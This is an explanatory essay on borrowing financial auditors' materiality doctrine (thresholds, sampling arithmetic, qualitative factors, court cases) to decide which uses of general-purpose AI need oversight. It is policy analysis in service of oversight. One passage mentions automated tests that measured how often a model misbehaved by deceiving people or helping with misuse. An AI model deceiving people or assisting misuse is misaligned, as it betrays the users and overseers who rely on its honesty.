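# Using audit materiality to decide which uses and providers of general-purpose AI need oversight

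## Why one AI model can need different oversight in different uses

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An advertising agency can use such a model to draft copy for a running shoe, and a hospital can use the same model to sort arriving patients by urgency. A government writing rules for AI has to decide whether they should follow the task, the model or the company that makes it. Financial auditors have long worked on a related problem. They cannot check every entry in a company's accounts, so they decide which errors would be big enough to matter, which they call *material*, and spend most of their time looking for those. The doctrine of materiality consists of the thresholds, exceptions and habits of judgment that auditors use to decide what is material.

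Suppose the model makes a serious error once in a thousand requests, and the agency and the hospital each send it 200 requests a day. Each then gets a bad output about once every five days. At the agency, a copywriter reads the draft, sees that it wrongly calls the shoe waterproof, and deletes the sentence. At the hospital, the bad output may put someone with a heart attack at the back of the queue. A nurse who reviews every ranking might catch it. If the ranking goes straight to the waiting-room screen, probably nobody will, and a correction the next morning won't help the patient. So the two uses differ in who bears the consequences of an error, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect.

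A general-purpose model has the same abilities and the same flaws from training wherever it is used, though its error rate may differ between tasks. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from speech recognition, which makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. These mistakes are an irritation in a dictation app, but when a court relies on the software for its transcripts, they can enter the official record and affect the outcome of a case. Speech recognition is a narrower technology than a general-purpose model, but a flaw in a general-purpose model can likewise matter more in one use than in another.

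Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, two Federal Reserve staff members writing in their own names, put the point as a formula. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the sum that banks use for loan losses (the chance of default, times the share lost, times the amount owed) to AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as producing text:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × how far it spreads

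The model's flaws mostly affect the probability of harm, while the severity and spread of that harm depend largely on how the model is used. Nagaraj and Lee therefore put an agent that makes irreversible payments in a different risk tier from one that writes internal memos, even though both run on the same base model. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave it to others to fit the formula to real deployments.

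### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic already sells a single model under two sets of rules. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which costs the same.

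The safeguards leave the model itself unchanged. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check for risky requests and keep Fable from answering them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, most Claude applications then pass a flagged cybersecurity question to an older model, Opus 4.8, and a flagged biology question to Opus 5. Fable and Mythos barely differ outside those subjects. On one test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene.

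The launch of an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 shows even more clearly that one test of a model's conduct can serve several uses. Anthropic reported how often Mythos 5 misbehaved in automated tests, for instance by deceiving people or helping with misuse, and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because it was the same model. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for some biologists, with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. The same test could cover this arrangement too, but each of the three needed its own decision about access.

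This case is only a partial example of oversight by use. Anthropic sorts uses by the subject of the request and by who the customer is, because it worries that somebody will build a weapon or break into a network. It does not sort them by how much harm an honest mistake would do, so the advertising agency and the hospital would both buy Fable on the same terms.

### Three places to attach a duty

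A *use* (also called a deployment or a use case) is a general-purpose model applied to a particular task, in a particular setting, for particular people. The *provider* is the company that develops a model or AI system and offers it to others. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities. In the hospital example, Anthropic is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Raman and colleagues use nearly the same terms, which they say largely match those in the EU's AI Act, but they also count websites that pass on other companies' models as providers. One organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. Under the AI Act, a deployer that modifies a model heavily enough may also take on a provider's obligations.

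A law can assign duties based on the use, the model or the provider. A *use-based threshold* depends on what an AI system is for, so the triage tool would face duties but the shoe advertisement would not. A *model-based threshold* depends on a property of the model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. The agency and the hospital share a model, so under this threshold either both would be using a regulated model or neither would. A *provider-based threshold* depends on a property of the company, such as its revenue or research spending, and can cover models the company has not yet released.

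Lawmakers can combine rules based on how AI is used with rules for general-purpose models. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act treats AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring, education and law enforcement as high-risk and has a separate category for general-purpose models.

The hospital example supports overseeing each use, because the stakes are visible only there. But there are also reasons to oversee the model itself. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends giving general-purpose models higher priority and more resources than less capable systems, because so many downstream applications may depend on them. A provider can also fix a flaw once, whereas a thousand deployers would each have to find it. However, the provider does not know about particular uses, such as the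 hospital's waiting-room screen.

### What auditors mean by "material"

A large company may record millions of transactions a year, so tracing every one back to an invoice would cost too much and delay the accounts until long after shareholders needed them. *How materiality is established in an audit or a review*, a guide by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, explains that auditors instead set a threshold and plan their work to detect errors that could exceed it, singly or together. They closely examine the accounts that could contain such an error and check the rest lightly. They then issue an opinion based on evidence, which, as Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, is not a guarantee.

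An error or a piece of information is material if it would probably change the decision of a reasonable person relying on the information. Official wordings vary a little. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) summarises the test in US securities law as whether a risk would probably matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy, sell or keep a company's shares. Suppose a company reports a profit of $100 million. No investor would act differently on learning that a clerk had booked $4,000 of train fares under the wrong heading, but most would if they learned that $30 million of the sales never happened. Size is not the only consideration, and the Journal of Accountancy has published a warning that an error is not immaterial just because it falls below a numerical threshold. According to a summary from the Mike Cottrell College of Business, the auditing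 standards assume that a reasonable reader knows some accounting, studies the statements with care and understands that auditors work only "to levels of materiality".

### The question, and the premise behind it

An auditor scales the work to the importance of each account. A regulator might likewise scale oversight to the importance of each use of an AI model, with heavy checks on a triage tool and almost none on an advertisement. This would help because there are far more uses than any public body could inspect. But harms from AI are harder to compare than accounting errors, which an auditor can add up in money and check against a single figure. There is no common unit for the harm from delaying a heart patient's treatment and the harm from a false claim about a shoe. Materiality also assumes a reader who has a decision to make, and it is unclear who that is when the person at risk is a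 patient who never sees a report about the model.

This approach assumes that the risk is in the use, which many researchers dispute. If the assumption is right, leaving the advertisement alone adds little risk. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a British financial firm relies on one outside AI provider for its customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the reading of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical, but they all fail at once if the provider fails. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that when many agents share a model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a shared fault. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further and notes that a model can cause harm without reaching an outside customer, so rules that operate at the point of use would miss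 some risks.

Some of these objections weaken the audit analogy more than others. Auditors already have rules for adding up small errors, so the problem of many minor uses of one model is at least familiar to them. A model with no outside customers is a harder case, because a regulator who rates customers' uses would have nothing to rate.

The way a model is used can also change, so a rating may be out of date within months. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, observes that a change of prompt or model can lead an agent to call new tools, read new data or trade more often, so that the documents describing its use no longer match what it does.

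### What already exists

Banking supervisors already apply parts of this idea. The same survey describes guidance from three supervisors on rating models by materiality. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority wants each model rated for materiality and complexity, and banks use the rating to decide what to validate first. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions ties the depth and frequency of review to a rating that includes the materiality of a model's impact. In guidance from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a model's purpose and the bank's exposure to it together determine its materiality, but the guidance excludes AI agents. Singapore's guidelines are similar.

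Securities law applies materiality to AI more directly, and the results are a reason for caution. US-listed companies must disclose their material risks, including those from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm and 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in them, and sorted both by type of risk. In half of the 1,901 incidents for which they had filings from both before and after the event, the company disclosed that type of risk in neither period. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news or to elections.

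In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot told a student to die, and the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered that kind of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but nothing in the filings matched that harm. Language models did most of the sorting, though their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples. The finding was weaker with seven types of risk instead of 24, but 42% of the incidents still had no match.

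The companies may not have broken any rule, because the test is what matters to investors, and lost readers in Turkey may never cost Alphabet anything. This standard is called *financial materiality*. *Impact materiality* counts harm to the people affected, whether or not it ever costs the company money. Anyone applying materiality to AI oversight has to choose between the two, and only impact materiality is much use to the patient in the queue.

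*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) reports that financial auditors in Japan also test a company's controls over an AI system that helps prepare its accounts, if those controls are material. Materiality here depends on the effect on the accounts, so these audits would miss a dangerous chatbot that doesn't affect them.

A larger literature applies the institutions of auditing to AI, but not the doctrine of materiality. *Financial Assurance* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications and information policy, calls financial accounting "an obvious referent" for AI assurance. It collects proposals for oversight boards and yearly checks of internal controls, but proposes no materiality test. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) also bases its approach partly on financial audits. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" based on the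 Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects accounting firms.

Brown comes closest to filling the gap. Brown heads a firm that audits AI and so has a commercial interest in the comparison with financial auditing, but openly acknowledges where it fails. An AI system can answer the same question differently on two runs, so an auditor has to decide how many answers make a fair sample and when variation amounts to a material misstatement. Brown thinks these questions can be answered but have not been yet. Verma and colleagues are less optimistic. They say AI auditing still lacks the standard tools, metrics and expertise that financial auditors take for granted.

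Two smaller works connect materiality and AI in other ways. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024), a framework for assessing how responsibly companies use AI, calculates a default materiality level and lets the user overrule it, much as auditors combine a number with judgment. *Beyond the 5% Rule* (2026), from the Texas accountants' society TXCPA, instead proposes using AI to help set materiality in ordinary audits.

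No author appears to have set out the whole proposal, in which a regulator would rate each use of a general-purpose model using a numerical threshold, factors that override it, a rule for adding up small risks, and judgment. The proposal applies auditing concepts to AI oversight by analogy, and it combines parts that different people developed for different purposes. Evidence that one part works, for example in a bank, does not show that the others work.

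## How auditors set a numerical threshold

Auditors call their threshold for a whole set of accounts *overall materiality*. They presume that errors adding up to more than this amount would matter to readers. To set it, the auditor picks a figure from the accounts, such as profit, and takes a percentage of it. The auditor then sets two lower amounts, one for planning the tests and one below which errors are too small to record. The auditor revises the amounts if the facts change during the audit.

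Many countries follow International Standard on Auditing 320, or ISA 320. The British edition, *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), leaves both the threshold and the percentage used to calculate it to the auditor's professional judgment. The American equivalent is AS 2105, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). AS 2105 takes its reasonable-investor test from the US Supreme Court (Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2020, *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors' decision making*). Auditors cannot calculate a dollar amount from that test, so the accounting firms have written percentages into their own manuals.

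### Choosing a base and a percentage

The auditor starts from a *base* (auditors usually say "benchmark"), a figure that should matter to readers of the accounts. Shareholders tend to look at profit, while a lender may care more about the assets it could claim if the company failed. ISA 320 mentions profit before tax as a common base for profit-making companies, and revenue or gross profit as alternatives when profit varies a lot from year to year.

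The percentage auditors use depends on the base, and is smaller for revenue than for profit because revenue is normally much larger. ISA 320 gives the examples of 5% of pretax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue for a non-profit body. *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms* (Eilifsen and Messier, 2015) compared the manuals of eight of the largest US firms and found them highly consistent on bases and percentages. According to *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019), six of the eight "expect, suggest, or require" 5% of pretax income. The 5% is a convention, and the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) warns against relying on it alone.

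European practice varies more. The Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB, 2022) examined the methods of the four largest firms and 495 of their audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. One firm normally set materiality at 3 to 5% of pretax profit, while another used 5 to 10%. Two firms used 0.5 to 1% of revenue, and the firm with the loosest range used 0.8 to 2%. The sample was not statistical, so the results describe only these audits.

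For a company with a pretax profit of $40 million and revenue of $1 billion, overall materiality is $2 million at 5% of profit but $5 million at 0.5% of revenue. If the company refuses to correct a $3 million error, an auditor using the profit base would normally qualify the opinion, which means telling readers that the accounts are sound except for this error. An auditor using the revenue base could give a clean opinion, unless something about the error other than its size made it material.

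Revenue was the single most common base that CEAOB found for commercial and industrial companies, used in 35% of audits against 32% for plain pretax profit. Including adjusted and averaged versions of profit brings the profit share to 42%. The choice of base can matter even more for financial companies. CEAOB gives the example of an insurer with assets of €300 billion and a pretax profit of €2 billion. Five percent of profit gives a threshold of €100 million, while 0.75% of assets gives €2.25 billion. The second figure is more than the whole year's profit, so an auditor using it would leave most of the income statement untested.

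Auditors may also adjust the base. If a factory fire wipes out most of one year's profit, 5% of what remains would be a tiny amount, and ISA 320 allows the auditor to use a "normalized" profit drawn from past results. *Audit Materiality and Audit Effort* (Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan, 2022) recounts an analysis by Brody and colleagues of the energy company Enron's 1997 accounts, which contained $51 million of uncorrected errors. Enron reported net income of $105 million that year, so a 5% threshold would have been about $5 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, used normalized income instead and arrived at a threshold of $55 million, just above the errors.

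Hallman and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Dwyer and colleagues, found that auditors adjusted the base in 61% of UK audits, and that the adjustment raised the threshold in 88% of those cases. This does not prove that auditors adjust the base to save work. Dwyer and colleagues studied 328 large UK companies and found higher audit fees where the auditor had adjusted the base, perhaps because unusual years take longer to audit.

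### Leaving room for errors nobody finds

Suppose the auditor of the $40 million company designed every test to catch errors of $2 million or more. Three accounts could each pass with a $900,000 error, leaving the financial statements wrong by $2.7 million. The auditor therefore plans the tests around a lower amount, *performance materiality*, to leave room for errors that the tests miss. At 75% of overall materiality, it is $1.5 million.

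Auditors also use judgment to set the size of this margin. An auditor who found many errors last year, or who doubts the company's internal controls, should leave a wider margin. Acito and colleagues report that the manuals Eilifsen and Messier studied limit the error an auditor may tolerate in testing to between 50 and 90% of overall materiality. In CEAOB's sample, the four firms' averages for existing clients ranged from 63 to 77%.

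An auditor ought to allow a wider margin for a new client, having no history with it. One of the four firms lowered its average from 63% to 51% in first-year audits, while another lowered its average only from 76% to 75%. In the UK, the FRC reported in 2017 that three firms had begun to encourage a lower figure for first-year audits.

The lowest of the three amounts is the *clearly trivial* threshold. Auditors keep a running list of the errors they find, leaving out any below this amount. In 84% of the audits CEAOB examined, the auditor had set it at 5% of overall materiality, which would be $100,000 in the example. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 14* requires the amount to be so low that the errors below it could not be material even when added together, along with any others the auditor has missed. In this company, an error of $400,000 is immaterial by itself but not clearly trivial, and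 it goes on the list because five of them would reach the $2 million threshold. In audits of corporate groups, the auditor also has to divide overall materiality among the subsidiaries.

Auditors often set these amounts before the year ends, so they may be working from a forecast. If the company expects a profit of $40 million but earns $24 million, the 5% threshold falls from $2 million to $1.2 million, and performance materiality drops to $900,000. ISA 320 requires auditors to revise overall materiality if they learn something that would have led them to set a different figure at the start. If the new figure is lower, they must also reconsider performance materiality and whether the planned tests are still enough. New information led auditors to revisit the amounts in 29% of CEAOB's audits. IAS Plus' *FRC publishes thematic review of auditors' materiality judgements* (2013) summarises an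 earlier FRC review of six UK firms, which found that auditors did not always consider revision properly. In most cases, they had also set the threshold at the highest level their firm allowed, whatever the risks.

### From the threshold to the amount of work

The threshold affects the work most directly when the auditor tests a sample. In *monetary-unit sampling*, the auditor treats an account as a long row of single dollars, picks some at random, and checks the invoice or other item that each one belongs to. An invoice for $300,000 is therefore three times as likely to come up as one for $100,000. The auditor also decides on a *tolerable error*, the most error to accept in that account, which can equal performance materiality or be lower. If the auditor expects no errors and wants 95% confidence, the formula, as the commercial site Ciferi gives it, is:

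sample size = account value × 3 ÷ tolerable error

For a $60 million account and a tolerable error of $1.5 million, that comes to 120 items.

The 3 comes from probability theory. If the account contains $1.5 million of error, then 2.5% of its dollars are wrong, and a random dollar has a 97.5% chance of being right. The chance that all 120 dollars are right is 0.975 to the power of 120, or about 5%. So if the auditor finds no errors, either the account contains less than $1.5 million of error or the auditor got a result that had at most about a 5% chance of happening. Ordinary survey statistics would not help here. The US National Academies explain that an audit sample often contains few errors or none, and with none the usual estimate of sampling uncertainty is zero, as if the auditor had checked every item.

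The choice of base carries through to the number of items:

| | 5% of $40 million profit | 0.5% of $1 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | $2 million | $5 million |
| Performance materiality (75%) | $1.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Clearly trivial (5%) | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Items to test in a $60 million account | 120 | 48 |

A sample of 48 takes less than half the work, but if it turns up no errors, the auditor can rule out only a much larger error. If profit fell to $24 million and the auditor revised the threshold, they would have to sample 200 items from the same account.

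Other tests depend on the threshold too. In another of CEAOB's examples, an auditor predicts a payroll of €81.8 million from last year's costs, new hires and pay rises, but the company recorded €80 million. The auditor accepts the €1.8 million gap if performance materiality is €2 million, but has to find out what caused it if performance materiality is €1.5 million.

Data from real audits show correlations in the direction that the formula predicts. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019), in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, used thresholds that auditors had reported to the PCAOB for 2,150 US companies. Thresholds near the loose end of the normal range were associated with fewer audit hours, lower fees and smaller proposed corrections. The loosest were also associated with more restatements, which are corrections to accounts already published. Dwyer and colleagues likewise found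 lower fees where thresholds were higher.

A higher threshold normally means a less thorough audit, but readers of accounts seem largely unaware of this. Christensen and colleagues asked 246 professional investors in the US and UK to evaluate a company, and the investors were slightly more willing to invest when the auditor's threshold was 10% of pretax income than when it was 4%. A regulator that published tolerable failure rates for AI would probably have to explain them carefully.

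### The same arithmetic for AI

A tester can treat requests to an AI model the way an auditor treats dollars. The tester draws requests at random, checks the outputs and counts the failures. If there are none, the formula for 95% confidence becomes:

number of tests = 3 ÷ tolerable failure rate

It takes about 300 tests without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

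The advertising agency and the hospital from the earlier example might each send the same model 200 requests a day. The agency might tolerate one bad draft in 100, because a copywriter reads them all, while the hospital might want fewer than one bad ranking in 10,000. The agency would then need a day and a half to collect enough requests for its test, and the hospital would need 150 days. Clinicians would also have to check every ranking, and the provider might well replace the model before they finished. The effort of testing therefore depends on the use, even when the model is the same, and for the most sensitive uses it may be more than a single deployer can manage.

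A good model can also fail this kind of test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is one in a thousand, a tenth of what the agency allows, it still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. Auditors therefore plan for a few errors and take a larger sample. To allow for one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the agency would run about 475 tests, and the same model would pass more than nine times in ten. At the hospital, the model would fail about 30 times in 30,000 tests, which is far too many.

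Auditors sometimes accept less certainty from a sample when they have other evidence, such as tests showing that the company's own controls work. At 90% confidence, the factor of 3 falls to 2.31, so the hospital would need 23,100 tests instead of 30,000. A nurse who reviews every ranking is one such control. But auditors rely on a control only after testing it, so the hospital would first need to find out how many bad rankings the nurse catches.

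All of this assumes that the tester samples at random from the real traffic of the use being tested, not from standard exam questions or another customer's traffic. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that teachers planning lessons use a model very differently from software developers, and that the data and users' behaviour can shift after release. A clean result at the agency is therefore almost no evidence about the hospital, where even a clean result in January may not hold in June. Company accounts are easier in this respect because last year's invoices don't change while the auditor samples them.

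The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure. An auditor can compare an invoice with a delivery note, but a hospital may never learn that a patient it ranked as low priority went home and had a heart attack. If reviewers recognise only three in four failures, the hospital needs 40,000 clean tests instead of 30,000. This adjustment is equivalent to setting performance materiality at 75%, but to make it the hospital would have to know what share of failures its reviewers miss.

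People sometimes disagree about what counts as a failure. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often. The developer replied that it met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group. A larger sample would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were counting different things. Vadlamani and colleagues consider safety even harder to define than fairness, and much work on it assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

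### Harm has no common unit

The formula gives the number of tests needed for a given tolerable failure rate, but it does not help anyone choose that rate. The agency's 1% and the hospital's 0.01% are assumptions. The auditor's 5% is also a convention, but it is a percentage of pretax profit, which can be measured. Every account is in money and the accounts add up to a total, so a $1 million invented sale and a $1 million unrecorded bill each change pretax profit by $1 million.

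Harm has no such unit, so a regulator who wanted one threshold for all uses of a model would have to decide how many delayed heart patients equal one wrongful arrest or one stolen medical record. Nagaraj and Lee's formula for expected harm has the same problem, because it multiplies by severity, and severities can be compared only on a common scale. Some fields have their own scale. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, which combines how long people live with how healthy they are, and a hospital could use it to compare two triage tools. It is much less useful for comparing a triage tool with software that screens job applicants. Vadlamani and colleagues find that measurable standards tend to be specific to one domain, such as environmental or financial law. Regulators could likewise set a separate threshold for each kind of use, though they would struggle to show that any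 two were equally strict.

Harm also has no total to take a percentage of. A larger company gets a larger threshold because its shareholders can absorb a larger error. It is much harder to justify letting a larger hospital misjudge more patients, but a fixed failure rate does this. At 0.01%, a hospital with 200 patients a day could have about seven bad rankings a year, while a national service with 200,000 a day could have about 7,300. ISA 320 also tells auditors to consider what readers need as a group and to disregard the effect of an error on particular individuals. That is reasonable for investors, but a hospital's errors harm particular individuals.

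The lack of a unit also affects sampling. Monetary-unit sampling automatically selects large items more often, because they contain more dollars. Requests to an AI model have no amounts attached, so a random sample is as likely to include any given request about a sprained ankle as one about a heart attack. If one patient in twenty has chest pain, 30,000 random tests would include only about 1,500 of them, enough to show a failure rate below 0.2% for that group but not below 0.01%. The hospital could sample chest-pain patients separately, but its doctors would have to decide which groups needed separate samples.

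## When a small amount still counts as material

A $300,000 error at a company with $1 billion in revenue is usually immaterial, since overall materiality might be $5 million. But many investors would want to know about the error if it turned a $200,000 loss into a reported profit of $100,000. Auditors call this a *qualitative factor*, a feature that can make an error material whatever its size. US courts developed the legal basis for this idea in cases about what companies tell their shareholders, and SEC staff applied it to company accounts in 1999.

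### What a reasonable shareholder would want to know

The standard legal definition of "material" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and five of its nominees had joined TSC's board. The board then proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National and asked shareholders to approve the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the voting papers left out facts about how much control National already had and whether the terms were good.

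A lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important. The justices feared that the looser test would lead managers afraid of lawsuits to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A regulator who demanded a report on every AI use that might conceivably cause harm would also risk being buried in trivial information.

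Northway only had to show that a reasonable shareholder would have given the missing facts real weight, not that they would have changed the vote. This makes the legal test a little easier to meet than one that asks whether the information would probably have changed a decision. The fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available, a phrase that the SEC staff later quoted. So materiality depends partly on what people already know. Most hospitals know that AI models sometimes invent facts, so another warning about it would add little, while a warning that the triage tool gives a lower priority to patients who write in broken English would add a lot.

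### Weighing probability against magnitude

Some facts concern events that may never happen. *Basic v Levinson* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a supplier to the steel industry called Basic, which had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks. Its representatives had been meeting with the buyer, Combustion Engineering, since 1976, and in December 1978 Basic's board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold their shares after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on the price and structure of the deal.

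The Court rejected that line. It weighed the probability of the merger against its magnitude for the company, so even uncertain talks could be material if the merger would be important enough. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reprints, evidence of probability includes board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations. Magnitude depends on factors such as the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price. The justices accepted that a fixed line is easier to follow, but thought that a test based on any single fact would cover too much or too little.

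The Court did not multiply probability by magnitude, but doing so shows where the method is fragile. Suppose an electricity company uses a general-purpose model to help balance its grid, and its engineers think there is a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that the model causes a $5 billion blackout. An airline uses the same model to answer refund requests, with a 1-in-10 chance each year of a mistake that costs $2 million. The expected costs are:

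- **Grid:** 1/10,000 × $5 billion = $500,000 a year
- **Refunds:** 1/10 × $2 million = $200,000 a year

The grid ranks first if the engineers' estimate is roughly right, but the refunds rank first if the true chance of a blackout is below 1 in 25,000. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the grid's expected cost could be as low as $50,000 or as high as $5 million.

The airline's estimate is much easier to check than the grid company's. If 100 airlines used the model this way, they should see about ten such mistakes a year. But it would take 30,000 years of operation without a blackout to show with 95% confidence, by the formula for clean tests, that the chance of one is below 1 in 10,000 a year. If 300 grid companies pooled their records, they would still need a century. So a company that wanted less oversight could put the chance at 1 in 100,000, and nobody could prove the figure wrong.

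Expected cost also leaves out who can afford the loss. An airline can pay $2 million once a decade, but a $5 billion blackout might bankrupt the electricity company and leave the public with most of the bill. A regulator might reasonably put the grid first even if the expected cost of blackouts were lower.

In *Basic*, the courts looked for concrete signs that a merger was coming. An inspector could likewise look for concrete signs of danger at the electricity company, which seems more useful than guessing a probability. The inspector can check whether the model can send commands to equipment or only advises, whether it has given a dangerous instruction in tests, and whether an operator has ever had to stop it, although the answers don't add up to a probability.

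### Evidence that falls short of statistical proof

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned Zicam, a cold remedy that reportedly brought in about 70% of Matrixx's sales. According to the shareholders who sued, doctors had been telling the company since 1999 about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. One researcher sent Matrixx older studies on the toxicity of zinc, an ingredient in the remedy. By September 2003, a doctor in Colorado had seen ten patients who had lost their sense of smell after using it.

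The next month, Matrixx announced that Zicam was "poised for growth". In November it warned investors that product liability claims could hurt the business, but did not mention that two customers had already sued. When the press reported in January 2004 that the US Food and Drug Administration was looking into complaints, the share price fell from $13.55 to $11.97.

Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because they were not statistically significant, meaning there were too few to rule out chance. All nine justices disagreed. "This is not a case about a handful of anecdotal reports," Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote, as quoted in The D&O Diary's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement for Securities Suit Materiality* (2011). The shareholders had plausibly alleged that Matrixx had evidence of a reliable causal link. The Court added that in many cases reasonable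 investors would not care about reports of side effects, so a large number of complaints is not automatically material.

The ruling is useful for rare AI failures because statistical proof can take a long time. Suppose three nurses report in the first month that the hospital's triage tool keeps ranking diabetic patients too low. A doctor points out that people with diabetes can have a heart attack without chest pain, and that the tool seems to rely on chest pain. Three cases prove little statistically, but together with a plausible cause they are a good reason to investigate at once.

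A regulator should be wary of copying the case's disclosure rule, which required Matrixx to publish material information only when its statements would mislead people without it. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*, ties the materiality of the reports to what Matrixx had said about Zicam's safety. Companies can therefore limit what they have to disclose by saying less, and an AI provider under the same rule could avoid reporting a flaw by making no claims about safety.

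### Why 5% is only a start

The SEC's Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 opens with a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. No item is wrong by more than 5%, so the managers and the auditor decide that the errors are immaterial. SEC staff answered that they could not assume errors were immaterial just because they fell below 5%. The staff did not object to using 5% as a first step, because a smaller error is unlikely to be material if nothing else is unusual. But they called measuring the error "only the beginning of an analysis" and said that relying exclusively on any percentage had no basis in law or in the accounting literature.

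The bulletin lists some of the factors that can make a small error material. An error may turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, or let the company appear to meet analysts' forecasts. It may affect the company's compliance with regulations or loan terms. It may raise managers' bonuses or conceal an unlawful transaction. An error in a small division can also be material if managers have told investors that the division is important to the company's future.

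Several of these factors involve a small error that moves the company across a threshold. Suppose a bank can demand repayment of a loan if the borrower's profit falls below $10 million. The borrower earns $9.9 million but reports $10.1 million. The error is only about 2% of profit, but it stops the bank from demanding repayment.

A deliberate error is not automatically material, but the staff regarded intent as possible evidence of materiality, since managers who deliberately shift profits by 1% presumably expect investors to care. US securities law also separately requires listed companies to keep accurate books "in reasonable detail", and a deliberate error can breach that requirement even if it is immaterial. What counts as reasonable depends on the size of the error, how it arose, what it would cost to fix and how clear the accounting rule was. An ordinary clerical slip will generally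 be considered reasonable, but a small misstatement that senior managers ordered to smooth out profits almost never will.

A regulator could divide AI duties in a similar way. Every deployer would keep a simple log of known failures and changes to safeguards, and only material uses would need expensive testing. The advertising agency could keep its log in a spreadsheet. Without the log, an inspector would have trouble telling whether a failure was an accident.

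### The complaint that the test is subjective

Many companies believed they could determine materiality by calculation alone until the SEC's 1999 bulletin, after which they had to predict what a court would think. Richard Zabel and James Benjamin, two lawyers at Akin Gump, complained in *Reviewing Materiality in Accounting Fraud* (2002) that it was unrealistic to expect auditors to work out what managers had intended, since direct evidence of intent is rare. They expected more cases to need long and expensive litigation. They also cited Harvey Pitt, who had argued before becoming SEC chairman that the bulletin gave qualitative factors at least as much weight as numbers, contrary to the accounting literature.

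In the SEC's announcement, its Chief Accountant, Lynn Turner, replied that the bulletin "does not break any new ground". Courts largely sided with the SEC's staff. Zabel and Benjamin describe the leading case, *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities* (2000), in which a company had reported growth every year for more than 50 years. Shareholders alleged that it had moved some revenue from 1995 into 1996 to keep the streak going. The trial judge dismissed the case because the amount was only 1.7% of revenue. The appeals court cited the bulletin and revived the case, because the shift allegedly hid both the end of the streak and a failure to meet analysts' forecasts.

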